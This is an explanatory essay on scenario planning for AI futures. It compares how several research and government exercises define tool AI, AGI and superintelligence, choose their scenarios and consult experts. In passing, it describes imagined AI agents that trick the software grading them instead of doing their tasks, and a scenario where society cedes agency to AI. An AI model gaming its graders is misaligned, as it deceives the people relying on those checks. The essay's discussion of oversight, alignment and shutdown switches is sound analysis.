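# Scenario planning for AI futures: comparing tool AI, AGI and superintelligence

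## What scenario planning is, and what tool AI, AGI and superintelligence mean

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions about a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several scenarios, each a coherent description of one possible future and the events leading to it, usually without a stated probability. They then compare the scenarios and check how a policy or investment would fare in each. Military strategists, oil companies and climate scientists have used the method for decades, and research institutes and governments have more recently applied it to artificial intelligence, where much of the debate concerns three kinds of system. Tool AI is capable AI that people direct and control, with limits on its autonomy and often on its generality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is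 AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario is a description of a world and how it came about, detailed enough for other people to test their decisions against it. It differs from a forecast, which is an estimate of how likely an event is, and from a plan, which sets out what someone should do.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cites experienced forecasters who gave AGI, by some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, also proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run AI, hold developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems, and license systems in tiers according to their capability.

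One example of a scenario is "Transformation Economy", one of five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In it, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, employers take humans out of the loop, many workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. The Office offers the scenario to civil servants for testing policies, without estimating its likelihood or basing recommendations on it. Suppose a department wants to fund retraining for office workers. The scheme might be worth funding in "Augmented Growth", another of the five, where labour markets adapt and many new roles appear, but in "Transformation Economy" there may be few jobs to retrain for. By comparing the two, the department learns that its scheme depends on an assumption about labour demand, and can consider what to do if that assumption is wrong.

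Scenario planning leaves out probabilities partly because adding detail makes any scenario less likely. If a scenario combines six independent developments, each 70% likely, the chance that all six happen is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A reader who judged scenarios by their probability would always favour the vaguest one, which would be of little use for testing a policy. The Government Office for Science gives another reason, arguing that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data will not resolve the uncertainty. That argument is open to doubt, since forecasters do assign probabilities to AI events.

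### From nuclear strategy to AI

The method grew out of planning for nuclear war. In the 1950s the physicist Herman Kahn studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. There was no historical record of such a war to extrapolate from, so he wrote out, step by step, how a crisis might begin, escalate and end. He called these accounts "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film and theatre. After leaving RAND, he founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and extended the technique to long-range social and economic questions.

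Pierre Wack brought it into business. As a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s, he gave managers scenarios in which the oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price rose steeply. The oil shock of 1973 followed, and Shell's managers had at least thought about such a world beforehand. In two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack held that scenarios help only if they change how managers see their own situation, and that a mere list of uncertainties does not do this. (The story of Shell's success comes largely from Shell's own planners, so it is weaker evidence for the method than its fame suggests.)

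Governments later adopted the method. Singapore took up Shell's approach in the 1990s, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came to rely on scenarios of population, growth and emissions. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists recent work by RAND, Shell and the climate panel among the models for its work on AI, along with Norwegian security planning. It also drew on "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 story by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that follows a single imagined timeline of AI progress.

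Three exercises have since applied the method to AI at length. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, which contains five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published *AI Pathways*, which describes two possible worlds of 2035, one of which relies on tool AI. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which updates a set of scenarios that it developed in 2023 and that UK departments have used to test policies.

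### Exploratory and normative scenarios

An exploratory scenario starts from what is uncertain today and describes what could happen. For example, "Plateau", in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, starts from the question of whether AI will keep improving as developers spend more on it, and describes a future where it does not. Developers run short of good training data. AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and investors withdraw. By 2027 the industry has turned to smaller, cheaper models for particular languages and uses, an outcome nobody in the story set out to bring about.

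Exploratory scenarios can become outdated quickly. In "Plateau", general-purpose agents still lose their way on long tasks in early 2026. But the Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that by February 2026 leading models could complete software engineering tasks of around 12 hours about half the time. The Office adds that the figure covers one type of work at partial reliability. Progress could still stall later, and "Plateau" remains useful for thinking about that possibility, but its early chapters already differ from what happened.

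Planners build a normative scenario by starting with a future that someone may want and working backwards to what would bring it about, which they call "backcasting". The tool AI half of *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, has this form. It describes a world that obtains many of the benefits people expect from AGI through controllable systems with limited agency, and looks for the conditions that would make that world possible. The scenario is normative in its construction, but Petrini and Erkers stop short of recommending it. *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the Foresight Institute's short announcement of the project, presents both futures as starting points for critique, not as predictions or endorsements.

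The two types also treat policy differently. The Government Office for Science leaves new UK government action out of its scenarios so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. Policies make up much of a normative scenario. Readers would be wrong to take "Plateau" as a proposal or the tool AI scenario as an estimate of where AI is heading.

### Autonomy, generality and capability

Aguirre separates the kinds of AI by three properties, each a matter of degree. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability to new tasks, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks, which other writers call the level of capability. He proposes reading "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" because he thinks the danger lies in combining high levels of all three in one system.

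| | Autonomy | Generality | Level of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Low, or confined within guaranteed limits | Narrow, or broad under close human control | Can exceed people at particular tasks |
| AGI ("full" AGI) | High; needs no help or oversight | Roughly all human intellectual tasks, and new ones it learns | At or above the top human experts |
| Superintelligence | High | All domains | Far beyond experts, even when they pool their knowledge |

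On this account, tool AI is any AI that does not combine all three of autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo is far better than people at Go, and beat the best human players, but it can do nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them under careful management. He says a tool is not necessarily safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

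Besides low autonomy, he requires that people be closely involved in what a tool does and make the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its developers must guarantee the limits on its actions. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers provide for aircraft. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for large neural networks, so his strict version of tool AI is partly a research programme.

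Definitions of AGI set different bars. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially every human cognitive task at top expert level, which, as he notes, no single person can do. He uses weaker labels for systems at the level of a typical professional or of an expert with limited autonomy. These are closer to the common definition of AGI as AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. He also mentions reports that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. The Government Office for Science sorts its futures by whether AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The middle level corresponds roughly to the common definition of AGI. The top level reaches Aguirre's full AGI, and perhaps the lower edge of superintelligence.

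### Where the term "tool AI" comes from

The term "tool AI" comes from Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. The Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) worked on making a future superhuman AI "friendly", meaning that its goals would be in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky declined to recommend the Institute. One of his objections was that it assumed any such AI would be an agent pursuing its own goals, when the AI might instead be a tool.

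Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. The software scores many routes and displays the best, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings and look again. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as working in two steps. In the first, either kind of program calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. In the second, an agent carries out A, whereas a tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and the alternatives. He reasoned that if programmers can separate the steps, they can always write the second one in its tool form.

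Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a supporter of the Institute. In the record of that exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), the idea appears as "Google Maps AGI", and Tallinn objects that a programmer could turn such a system into an agent by adding a simple loop. When Karnofsky published the idea, the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, acknowledged that the Institute had not addressed it in clear writing. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky then did so in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he preferred the name "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

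The meaning of "tool AI" has shifted since. Karnofsky wanted to limit only autonomy. He wrote of a "tool-AGI", and the AGI under discussion was a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which most people would now call superintelligence. Aguirre's tools must not approach that level unless they are narrow or firmly under control. People who say they favour tool AI may therefore mean quite different machines, from a better AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes) to an all-knowing adviser that never acts.

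### One task, three kinds of system

To design a drug that blocks a protein a disease depends on, someone has to choose the protein, find a molecule that binds to it, make the molecule, and test it in cells, then in animals, and finally in patients.

With tool AI, researchers choose the protein. A narrow model in the style of AlphaFold predicts its shape, and another generates molecules and ranks them by how well they should bind and how toxic they might be. Chemists then decide which molecules to make, and when the laboratory results don't match the ranking, they adjust the settings and run the search again. Doctors design the trial, and a regulator rules on the results. The tools can be far better than people at their own step, and can do it with little computation. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model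 of 2023.

With AGI, someone could state the goal, and the system would read the literature, pick the protein, design the molecules, order them from a laboratory, interpret the results and manage the trial. Aguirre's example is a research hospital where one system reads every new paper, suggests diagnoses, designs treatments, runs clinical trials and schedules the staff, at or above the level of the hospital's best specialists. People would still set the aim, give legal permission, do the physical work that robots could not, and volunteer as patients. They could also supervise, but the work would no longer depend on supervision, and each check would slow it down.

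Superintelligence is harder to picture. Aguirre suggests, as a minimum, a great many AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating superbly. Such a system might design a kind of drug no chemist had thought of, or find a way to prevent the disease so that the drug wasn't needed. Reviewers could see whether patients recovered but might be unable to understand why, so they would have to accept or refuse the treatment on results alone. Aguirre doubts that people would keep even the power to refuse for long.

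Real projects may fall between these cases. In "Big AI", another scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI agents carry out long sequences of drug discovery work towards objectives set by people, who stay involved because the agents are not perfectly reliable. These systems are agents by Karnofsky's test, since they execute what they calculate, but they might count as tools by Aguirre's if someone could guarantee their limits.

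### A limit and two levels

AGI and superintelligence are levels of capability, whereas tool AI, as its advocates usually propose it, is a deliberate limit on what people build or on what they let a system do. The categories can overlap, as in Karnofsky's tool-AGI, because a system can be very capable and still lack the power to act. The Government Office for Science makes the same distinction, listing how capable AI becomes as one uncertainty and placing how much autonomy people grant it under another.

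The levels may also arrive without any general decision to build them. Companies are pursuing AGI on purpose, and Aguirre insists that governments could stop them. But if governments do nothing, one company can bring AGI about, whatever everyone else prefers. In "Take-Off", the fastest of the UK scenarios, developers neglect safety because they are racing one another. A limit, by contrast, has to bind everyone who could exceed it, and keep binding them as the technology gets cheaper.

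For the same reason, a world of modest AI is not necessarily a tool AI world. In the milder ending of "Plateau", people come to regard AI as just another tool, and their daily life might look much like life under a tool AI policy. They live that way because the technology stalled. If a laboratory found a way past the obstacle, nothing in that world would stop it from building AGI, whereas a tool AI policy would have to stop it. Under such a policy, people would also be giving up something within their reach, which people in "Plateau" are not. Aguirre grants that cures for many diseases would come later with tools alone, and calls the delay "a real cost". He accepts it because a society that waits can still build AGI once it knows how to do so safely.

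## How the futures to be compared are chosen

AI could develop in far more ways than anyone can write up, so planners need a rule for picking a few. Some take two uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and describe the four futures that result. Others list the combinations of many factors and discard most of them, or pick a future they think the debate has neglected. Tool AI is easy to leave out because that future depends on people choosing not to build something they could build.

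### Two uncertainties, four futures

The simplest method starts from critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. Planners choose two, draw each as a line between opposite extremes, and cross the lines. They then write a story for each of the four quadrants.

The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI), two membership organisations, used this rule to think about AI in research up to 2035. They first collected their members' strategic questions, visions of success and warnings about mistaken assumptions, which *AI Scenarios Strategic Context* (ARL/CNI, 2024) set out for participants to read before a workshop. Their guiding question was how to enable the full potential of AI in research and knowledge. More than 300 members contributed in some way, and leaders from a joint task force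 identified the four scenarios.

*The ARL/CNI 2035 Scenarios* (ARL/CNI, 2024) calls its two uncertainties "societal intentionality" and "societal adaptation". Intentionality is how far people anticipate the effects of AI when they design it. Adaptation covers how widely society adopts AI and how well it responds to the change. In the scenario "Democratizing AI", careful design and open access to knowledge give people new abilities. In "Technocratic AI", technology companies concentrate on consumer products and research changes little. In "Divisive AI", society hastily adopts biased and faulty systems. In "Autonomous AI", AI becomes an increasingly independent partner in research, and society has "knowingly and unknowingly given up increasing agency" to it.

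The two axes leave much of each scenario open. ARL/CNI list 17 further uncertainties, including the policy environment, the workforce and the balance of human and AI agency, and the writers had to decide how each turns out in each scenario. Neither axis measures AI's autonomy or capability, so the writers chose those too. They made AI highly autonomous in one of the four scenarios, but they could have written a world of careful design and wide adoption without that autonomy. The introduction describes a range of futures that reaches as far as AGI, but even in "Autonomous AI" developers have not fully achieved it. A librarian therefore couldn't use the set to compare tool AI with AGI, though ARL/CNI had not set out to make that comparison.

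Adaptation also combines how quickly people adopt AI with how well they respond to its problems, and the two can differ. In "Divisive AI", people adopt AI quickly but respond to its problems badly, so the scenario is hard to place on an axis from limited to extensive adaptation. The scenarios can also be reinterpreted. In a later toolkit for library leaders, ARL/CNI kept the two axes but renamed three of the four scenarios. "Divisive AI" became "Laissez-faire AI", which describes the cause of the trouble rather than its effect.

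Still, there is a good case for the rule. A workshop can agree on two uncertainties in about a day, and people can keep four worlds in mind while they discuss a budget. Using opposite extremes also makes it harder to write four versions of the same expected future. If the two uncertainties bear directly on the decision, the scenarios probably will too. The rule suits a group that knows what it has to decide and can accept scenarios in which every other factor varies with those two uncertainties.

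### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis lets planners vary more factors separately than the standard four-quadrant matrix does. Planners list the possible states of each factor, form every combination of states, and remove the inconsistent ones. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies this method to AI with 14 factors, including the speed of technical change, racing between developers, and international governance.

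The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of states. Two factors with four states each give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and four such factors give 4⁴ = 256. For their 14 factors, most of which have three states and the rest four, Kilian and colleagues calculate 15,116,544. (They state that the model has 47 states in all, but the numbers they multiply add up to 46.)

Planners cannot read 15 million futures, so they look for pairs of states that cannot both be true. Each pair they rule out removes every combination that contains it. This step, called cross-consistency assessment, takes much less work than checking every combination, because the number of pairs grows more slowly than the number of combinations. If factor *i* has *nᵢ* states, there are *n₁* × *n₂* × … combinations, but the number of pairs is only the sum of *nᵢ* × *nⱼ* over every two different factors. Four factors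 with four states each have 256 combinations but need only 96 checks. By the same formula, the states that Kilian and colleagues multiply to get more than 15 million combinations would need 981 checks.

The checking is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. Two states may be logically incompatible, such as a company being both first and third in a race, or may merely seem unlikely to occur together. Kilian and colleagues include likelihood openly. They ask experts to rate how probable and how consequential each state is, then average the ratings for each pair. Other planners remove unlikely pairs along with impossible ones, so readers have to look at the reasons to tell whether a pair was judged impossible or only unlikely.

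The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined this method with expert workshops when it built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It started with five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, the level of use, and geopolitics. For each, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts tested each outcome against every other and threw out the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. GO-Science published the results in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

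The vote had a different purpose from the consistency check. The eight futures that lost were coherent, and some may have been more likely than the five that won. This makes sense for testing policies, since a department would learn little more from five similar futures than from one. But it means readers can't infer how probable a kind of future is from the number of scenarios that depict it.

In its 2026 update, which included changes prompted by reviewers' comments, the Office kept the uncertainties broadly the same but separated labour displacement from adoption. The old category combined how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs, much as ARL/CNI's "adaptation" combines adoption and response. There are now six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5 instead of being set to one of two extremes. "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected,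 scores 1 for capability, adoption and labour displacement, 3 for distribution and global cooperation, and 4 for security. The scores are relative to the present and to what could happen by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond today's.

Six scales of five points would allow 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles, but the Office gives no count of combinations for the update. It rewrote all the scenarios while keeping many of the earlier themes, and it added "Augmented Growth" to balance the risks with more opportunities. That is a reasonable aim for a set that every department will use, but it is a choice about tone that the Office could not have derived from the combinations.

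### A worked example: 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has published enough of its procedure to show how it chose its parameters. It began with 25 that could change important decisions about AI, such as where billions in investment should go, and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It dropped job loss because that depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become, and public backlash because that affects the future mainly through other parameters, for example by making an international agreement more likely.

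CFG turned the nine into yes-or-no conditions:

- AI agents can reliably do common, clearly defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps.
- AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold ("automated AI research"), whether or not anyone uses them that way.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers know a method for making AI share their goals even when people can no longer check its work ("scalable alignment").
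- The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.
- The US and China have both launched big projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

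Nine conditions with two states each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG lists four exclusions. The counts below are calculated from those exclusions and do not appear in CFG.

| Combinations removed | Share kept | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 512 |
| No automated AI research, together with unsolved alignment or an escalating US–China race (two exclusions) | 5/8 | 320 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no binding agreement | 7/8 | 280 |
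| One pairing of open-weight models and guardrails | 3/4 | 210 |

The first cut depends on three conditions, which can be combined in eight ways. It keeps all four combinations that include automated research. Of the four without it, the cut removes the three that have unsolved alignment, an escalating race, or both. Five of the eight combinations remain, which leaves 512 × 5/8 = 320 futures. The later cuts depend on other conditions, so the shares can be multiplied: 320 × 7/8 = 280, and 280 × 3/4 = 210.

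Some reasons for excluding combinations are stronger than others. The one about the front-runner is close to a logical necessity, because if an American company is a year ahead of everybody, the US lead over China can't be less than a year. CFG allows the combination when there is an international agreement to coordinate development. (Its explanation reverses its own definition of a narrow lead, but the exclusion makes sense under the definition in its list.) The conflict involves three conditions at once, so checking only pairs would have missed it.

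CFG rules out an arms race without automated research, on the view that governments would not treat AI as a security priority until research gains were exponential. But governments might race because they expect such gains. A reader who agrees can restore the excluded combinations, which raises the total number of combinations from 210 to 252.

The cut concerning open-weight models has nothing to do with consistency. CFG says that such models could exist without large-scale misuse, and that it left this possibility out because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. So 70 combinations disappear for the sake of relevance. (The code that CFG prints for this exclusion removes the cases with weak guardrails, the opposite of what its explanation describes. Either version removes a quarter.)

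Together, the exclusions also tilt the pool towards fast progress. Half of the original 512 combinations include automated research, compared with 168 (80%) of the 210 that remain. The team therefore had far more fast futures than slow ones to group, though these shares are not probabilities.

CFG's team then used its judgement to reduce the remaining 210 combinations to about ten narratives. It grouped combinations that told a similar story and identified the groups it considered essential. For a US–China escalation, it fixed three conditions (automated research, a narrow US lead and no agreement) and asked whether changing any other condition would alter what a policymaker should do. If not, it merged the variation into another scenario. CFG says it had no fixed target for the number of scenarios, but also that it aimed for ten at most.

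Outside experts then persuaded the team that an AI arms race could end in a long standoff as well as in open conflict, so the team gave "Arms Race" two endings. It also wrote a new ending for "Take-off" in response to competitive Chinese models such as DeepSeek. CFG presents the five scenarios on two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether development is centralised or decentralised. It had chosen morphological analysis because the method can handle more than two axes, but it shows only two to make the scenarios easier to follow.

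Morphological analysis is worth the effort mainly because it leaves a record. A critic can identify the exclusion that removed a future and recalculate without it, which nobody can do with the discussion in which ARL/CNI's task force chose its four worlds. But starting with 512 combinations can make the result look more systematic than it is. CFG's stated exclusions removed 302 of them. The team dropped almost all of the remaining 210 because it judged them less important than other futures or nearly identical to them, and CFG describes the procedure as pragmatic and not universally replicable.

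### Where tool AI can appear

Each choice of factors makes some futures impossible to describe. In the UK set, three features together exclude a world that has agreed to build tools instead of AGI.

The exclusion of new UK policy plays only a small part. It doesn't apply to other governments, so it cannot by itself keep a global limit out. The way the Office measures capability matters more. Its scale refers to the most capable general-purpose systems. Suppose that by 2030 developers have built narrow systems far better than any scientist at designing proteins and materials, while general systems have improved only modestly because governments restricted them. That world would score 1 for capability, like a world where the research had failed. (The Office does consider narrower systems under other headings, such as adoption.)

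At the upper end of the scale for global cooperation, nations agree on shared standards for governing AI while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. The Office stresses that the ends of its scales are not absolute limits, but a worldwide agreement to stop short of AGI would go well beyond the most cooperative outcome it describes.

Limited autonomy also appears in other forms. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, and legal, social and safety concerns lead people to limit AI's access and autonomy. In "Augmented Growth", AI could automate most of what a remote worker does, but law, public attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep humans in the loop for most tasks. Allied countries in that future share safety standards, but these are meant to make systems secure and leave developers free to build more capable ones. People in both futures restrict how they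 use AI, but they don't decide together what to build.

Other scenario sets leave even less room for a decision to stay with tool AI. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* presents four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down. If planners vary only the pace of progress, they can't distinguish a society that chose to stay with tool AI from one whose laboratories were unable to get further.

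CFG's binding agreement would deliberately limit AI by restricting models above some threshold of computation, risk or capability, either everywhere or outside designated international companies. Of the 210 combinations left after the exclusions, 120 include an agreement. Twelve of those also have no economically useful agents and no automated research, which is as close as the nine conditions come to a tool AI world. Another nine have the same technical limits but no agreement.

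Even the 12 match imperfectly, because a combination records which conditions hold but not why. A world where the agreement keeps people from building capable agents has the same nine answers as one where engineers tried to build them and failed.

CFG also excludes the combinations in which alignment is unsolved and automated research is absent, on the grounds that alignment matters less when AI is not very capable. Taken literally, this means that alignment is solved in all 12 remaining candidates for tool AI. But Aguirre prefers tools because people do not yet know how to build AGI safely, so the world he wants, where alignment is unsolved and people therefore hold back, is among the excluded combinations. CFG probably meant the solved cases to stand for the unsolved ones as well, which would do no harm for most of its purposes, but for tool AI it removes the reason to hold back.

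Among the published scenarios, narrow AI appears in "Plateau", where technical limits hold AI back. "Diplomacy" comes closer to a governed path, since a major incident slows the training of large models. But in one of that scenario's endings, CFG still expects AI to come near the top of CFG's benchmark for automating AI research, though at a controlled pace. The grid could have described a tool AI world, but the team did not include a scenario about one when it chose the futures it thought mattered most.

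### Starting from a neglected future

*AI Pathways* avoids this problem by choosing its futures directly. The Foresight Institute explains that discussion tends to focus on a few well-known trajectories, often involving AGI, short timelines or centralised control. It chose tool AI and d/acc, two futures that were "often mentioned, but rarely explored in detail". D/acc, short for decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration, means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. For each future, Petrini and Erkers assume that society has taken that path and work out the rest from there, rather than deriving the future from a grid.

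One reason to choose a future this way is that readers may learn more from the first detailed account of it than from another account of a race to AGI, which many writers have already described. Grids can also have gaps like those in the UK and CFG examples, and a team that suspects a gap can go straight to it. A detailed account also lets critics who find tool AI unrealistic point to the step they think would fail, which is difficult when tool AI is named but not described.

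A future may also be neglected because few people find it believable. Choosing it deliberately skips a consistency check that might have exposed a contradiction, so readers of the finished scenario have to look for contradictions themselves. Sympathy can influence the choice too, since people tend to notice when ideas they like are neglected. None of this counts against tool AI in particular, but its inclusion in *AI Pathways* shows only that the authors thought it deserved attention.

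The two chosen futures also concern different choices: what kind of system people build (tool AI), and which technologies they speed up and who controls them (d/acc). A society could pursue both, and the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) covers how they might be combined. The episode presents them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI", but that race is not one of the two scenarios.

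Readers who want to compare tool AI with AGI or superintelligence must take the second scenario from a different exercise. They might set the tool AI scenario for 2035 beside the UK's "Take-Off", which describes 2030, or beside CFG's scenario of nearly the same name. These scenarios rest on different assumptions about economics, politics and the pace of research, so the decision to build tools may not be the reason life looks better in one than in another. A cleaner comparison would start both futures from the same present and vary only the decision about whether to build AGI.

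## Who is interviewed and what they are asked

After choosing its futures, a team has to explain how each could come about. Few teams know enough about machine learning, labour markets, Chinese politics and biology to do that alone, so most consult other people through interviews, workshops, questionnaires or comments on drafts. The choice of people affects what ends up in a scenario, and so does the timing, because someone who has already read the scenario may answer differently from someone who hasn't.

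### What interviews contribute

Writers often know how a scenario ends before they know what causes it. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The organisers gave 12 participants two hopeful futures for 2045 and asked how the world had got there. In one, "The Singularis", people physically enhanced by AI live in harmony with unenhanced people. Participants proposed that patients had asked for enhancements to treat chronic illness or disability, regulators had approved them, and the treatments had gradually given people abilities that nobody has today.

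In "Rising Choir", the other future, the world economy has grown twentyfold. Participants pointed out that many countries expect fewer workers (China's population might fall to 700 million by 2060). That growth would therefore require robots and higher productivity to make up for the missing workers, or a shift of growth to younger regions such as Africa and Latin America. A writer can then build these conditions into the story. Participants also objected to the ten-hour working week in "The Singularis", because some people get satisfaction and status from their jobs.

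Disagreements help when they show what an outcome depends on. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Some participants thought a superintelligence might solve all problems. Others replied that many global problems persist for lack of political will, not ideas. A scenario writer who has heard both views will have to say who acts on the superintelligence's advice, and why.

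Interviews don't need a representative sample to expose an assumption that the writers missed. One person who knows about population decline is enough. But a dozen well-chosen people can't establish what most experts think, even if the interviews are good at finding reasons.

### From recruitment to the revised draft

Some teams recruit to fill gaps in their own knowledge. CFG looked for people who knew about AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, US national security and the biological risks of AI. Other teams start from the people they know. Most participants in the Washington workshop had some connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute, such as a seat on an advisory board. Those connections may be how the organisers got two former members of Congress to spend a day discussing 2045, but people with ties to the hosts are also less likely to question the premise of the exercise.

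In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same few main questions, so that the team can compare answers, and adds follow-up questions as the conversation goes on. The follow-ups can reveal causes that the team had not thought of, which a fixed questionnaire would miss.

The team then breaks each interview into separate claims, labels them, and groups them by theme. In the Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), for example, a worldwide network of futures researchers collected the views of 55 experts and thought leaders on how to govern AGI. The Finland Futures Research Centre (FFRC, 2023) lists four key themes for that material: how AGI might emerge by itself, values and alignment, regulation, and control. Sorting makes hundreds of remarks manageable, but it can hide differences. Two people may both say that tool AI needs strict liability law, one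 because it would deter companies from building AGI and the other because it would compensate victims. A scenario writer needs to know both reasons, since the law might achieve one aim and fail at the other.

Next, the team sends a draft to the people it consulted, who can correct mistakes and object to how the parts fit together. CFG began inviting experts in July and August 2024, shared a first draft in September and held structured feedback sessions in November. Experts who had been unavailable commented in writing or by phone between January and April 2025. CFG grouped the comments by similarity, checked them for consistency and listed the changes to make.

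Contributors may not agree with the result, since writers don't have to accept every comment. Cass-Beggs and da Mota invited workshop participants to comment on their draft but warn that the final text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. The Foresight Institute adds a similar warning to its list of contributors to *AI Pathways*. A well-known name on such a list is evidence that the writers heard an informed view, but not that the person thinks the scenario is likely or desirable.

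### Delphi studies and looser feedback

People in a workshop can respond to one another's arguments, but they may also defer to the most senior person in the room. The Delphi method is meant to keep the exchange of arguments without the pressure to defer. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasoning and may revise their own.

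IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade press article, describes a large study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI over three anonymous rounds. When the experts were asked for their top three concerns, their answers varied widely, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, reached only 26.8%. Because everyone answered the same question, the researchers could measure how much the experts disagreed.

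CFG says it used elements of the Delphi method. It describes comments on drafts, online discussions and targeted questions, but does not mention repeated anonymous ratings. This process was enough to improve the scenarios, but not to show how many of the experts found "Take-off" plausible or whether the discussions had brought their views closer together.

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results of a Real-Time Delphi, a Delphi variant without separate rounds. The questionnaire was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and participants could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and edit their own. The Millennium Project promised in the instructions not to attach names to answers unless participants signed them. The format suits busy people, but someone who visits only on the first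 day sees almost none of the debate.

The study collected ratings and comments, which can conflict. Seventy percent of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the idea that people and automatic systems should be able to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. But one respondent warned that a shutdown could itself do damage, that someone might trigger it by mistake, and that an attacker could exploit the switch, and suggested turning off separate modules instead. A scenario writer who saw only the ratings would include the switch but overlook the plausible risk of an accident.

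### Who was on the panels

| Exercise | People | Who they were | How they took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, tool AI | 13 | Researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Google | Interviews and comments on drafts |
| Foresight Institute, d/acc | 13 others | Technologists, company and nonprofit staff | Interviews and comments on drafts |
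| CFG | About 20 | Academia, civil society and government; no direct industry affiliations | Comments on drafts and online discussions |
| GO-Science, original set | More than 70 | Industry, academia and policy | Consultation and workshops |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | About 30 | Security and intelligence officials, AI researchers, industry representatives | One-day workshop |
| Lempert and colleagues | 12 | Business leaders, financiers, former politicians, technologists, officials, policy experts | One-day workshop |
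| The Millennium Project, first phase | 55 | AGI experts and thought leaders | Interviews, written answers and other sources |
| The Millennium Project, second phase | 229 | Wider international panel | Real-Time Delphi |

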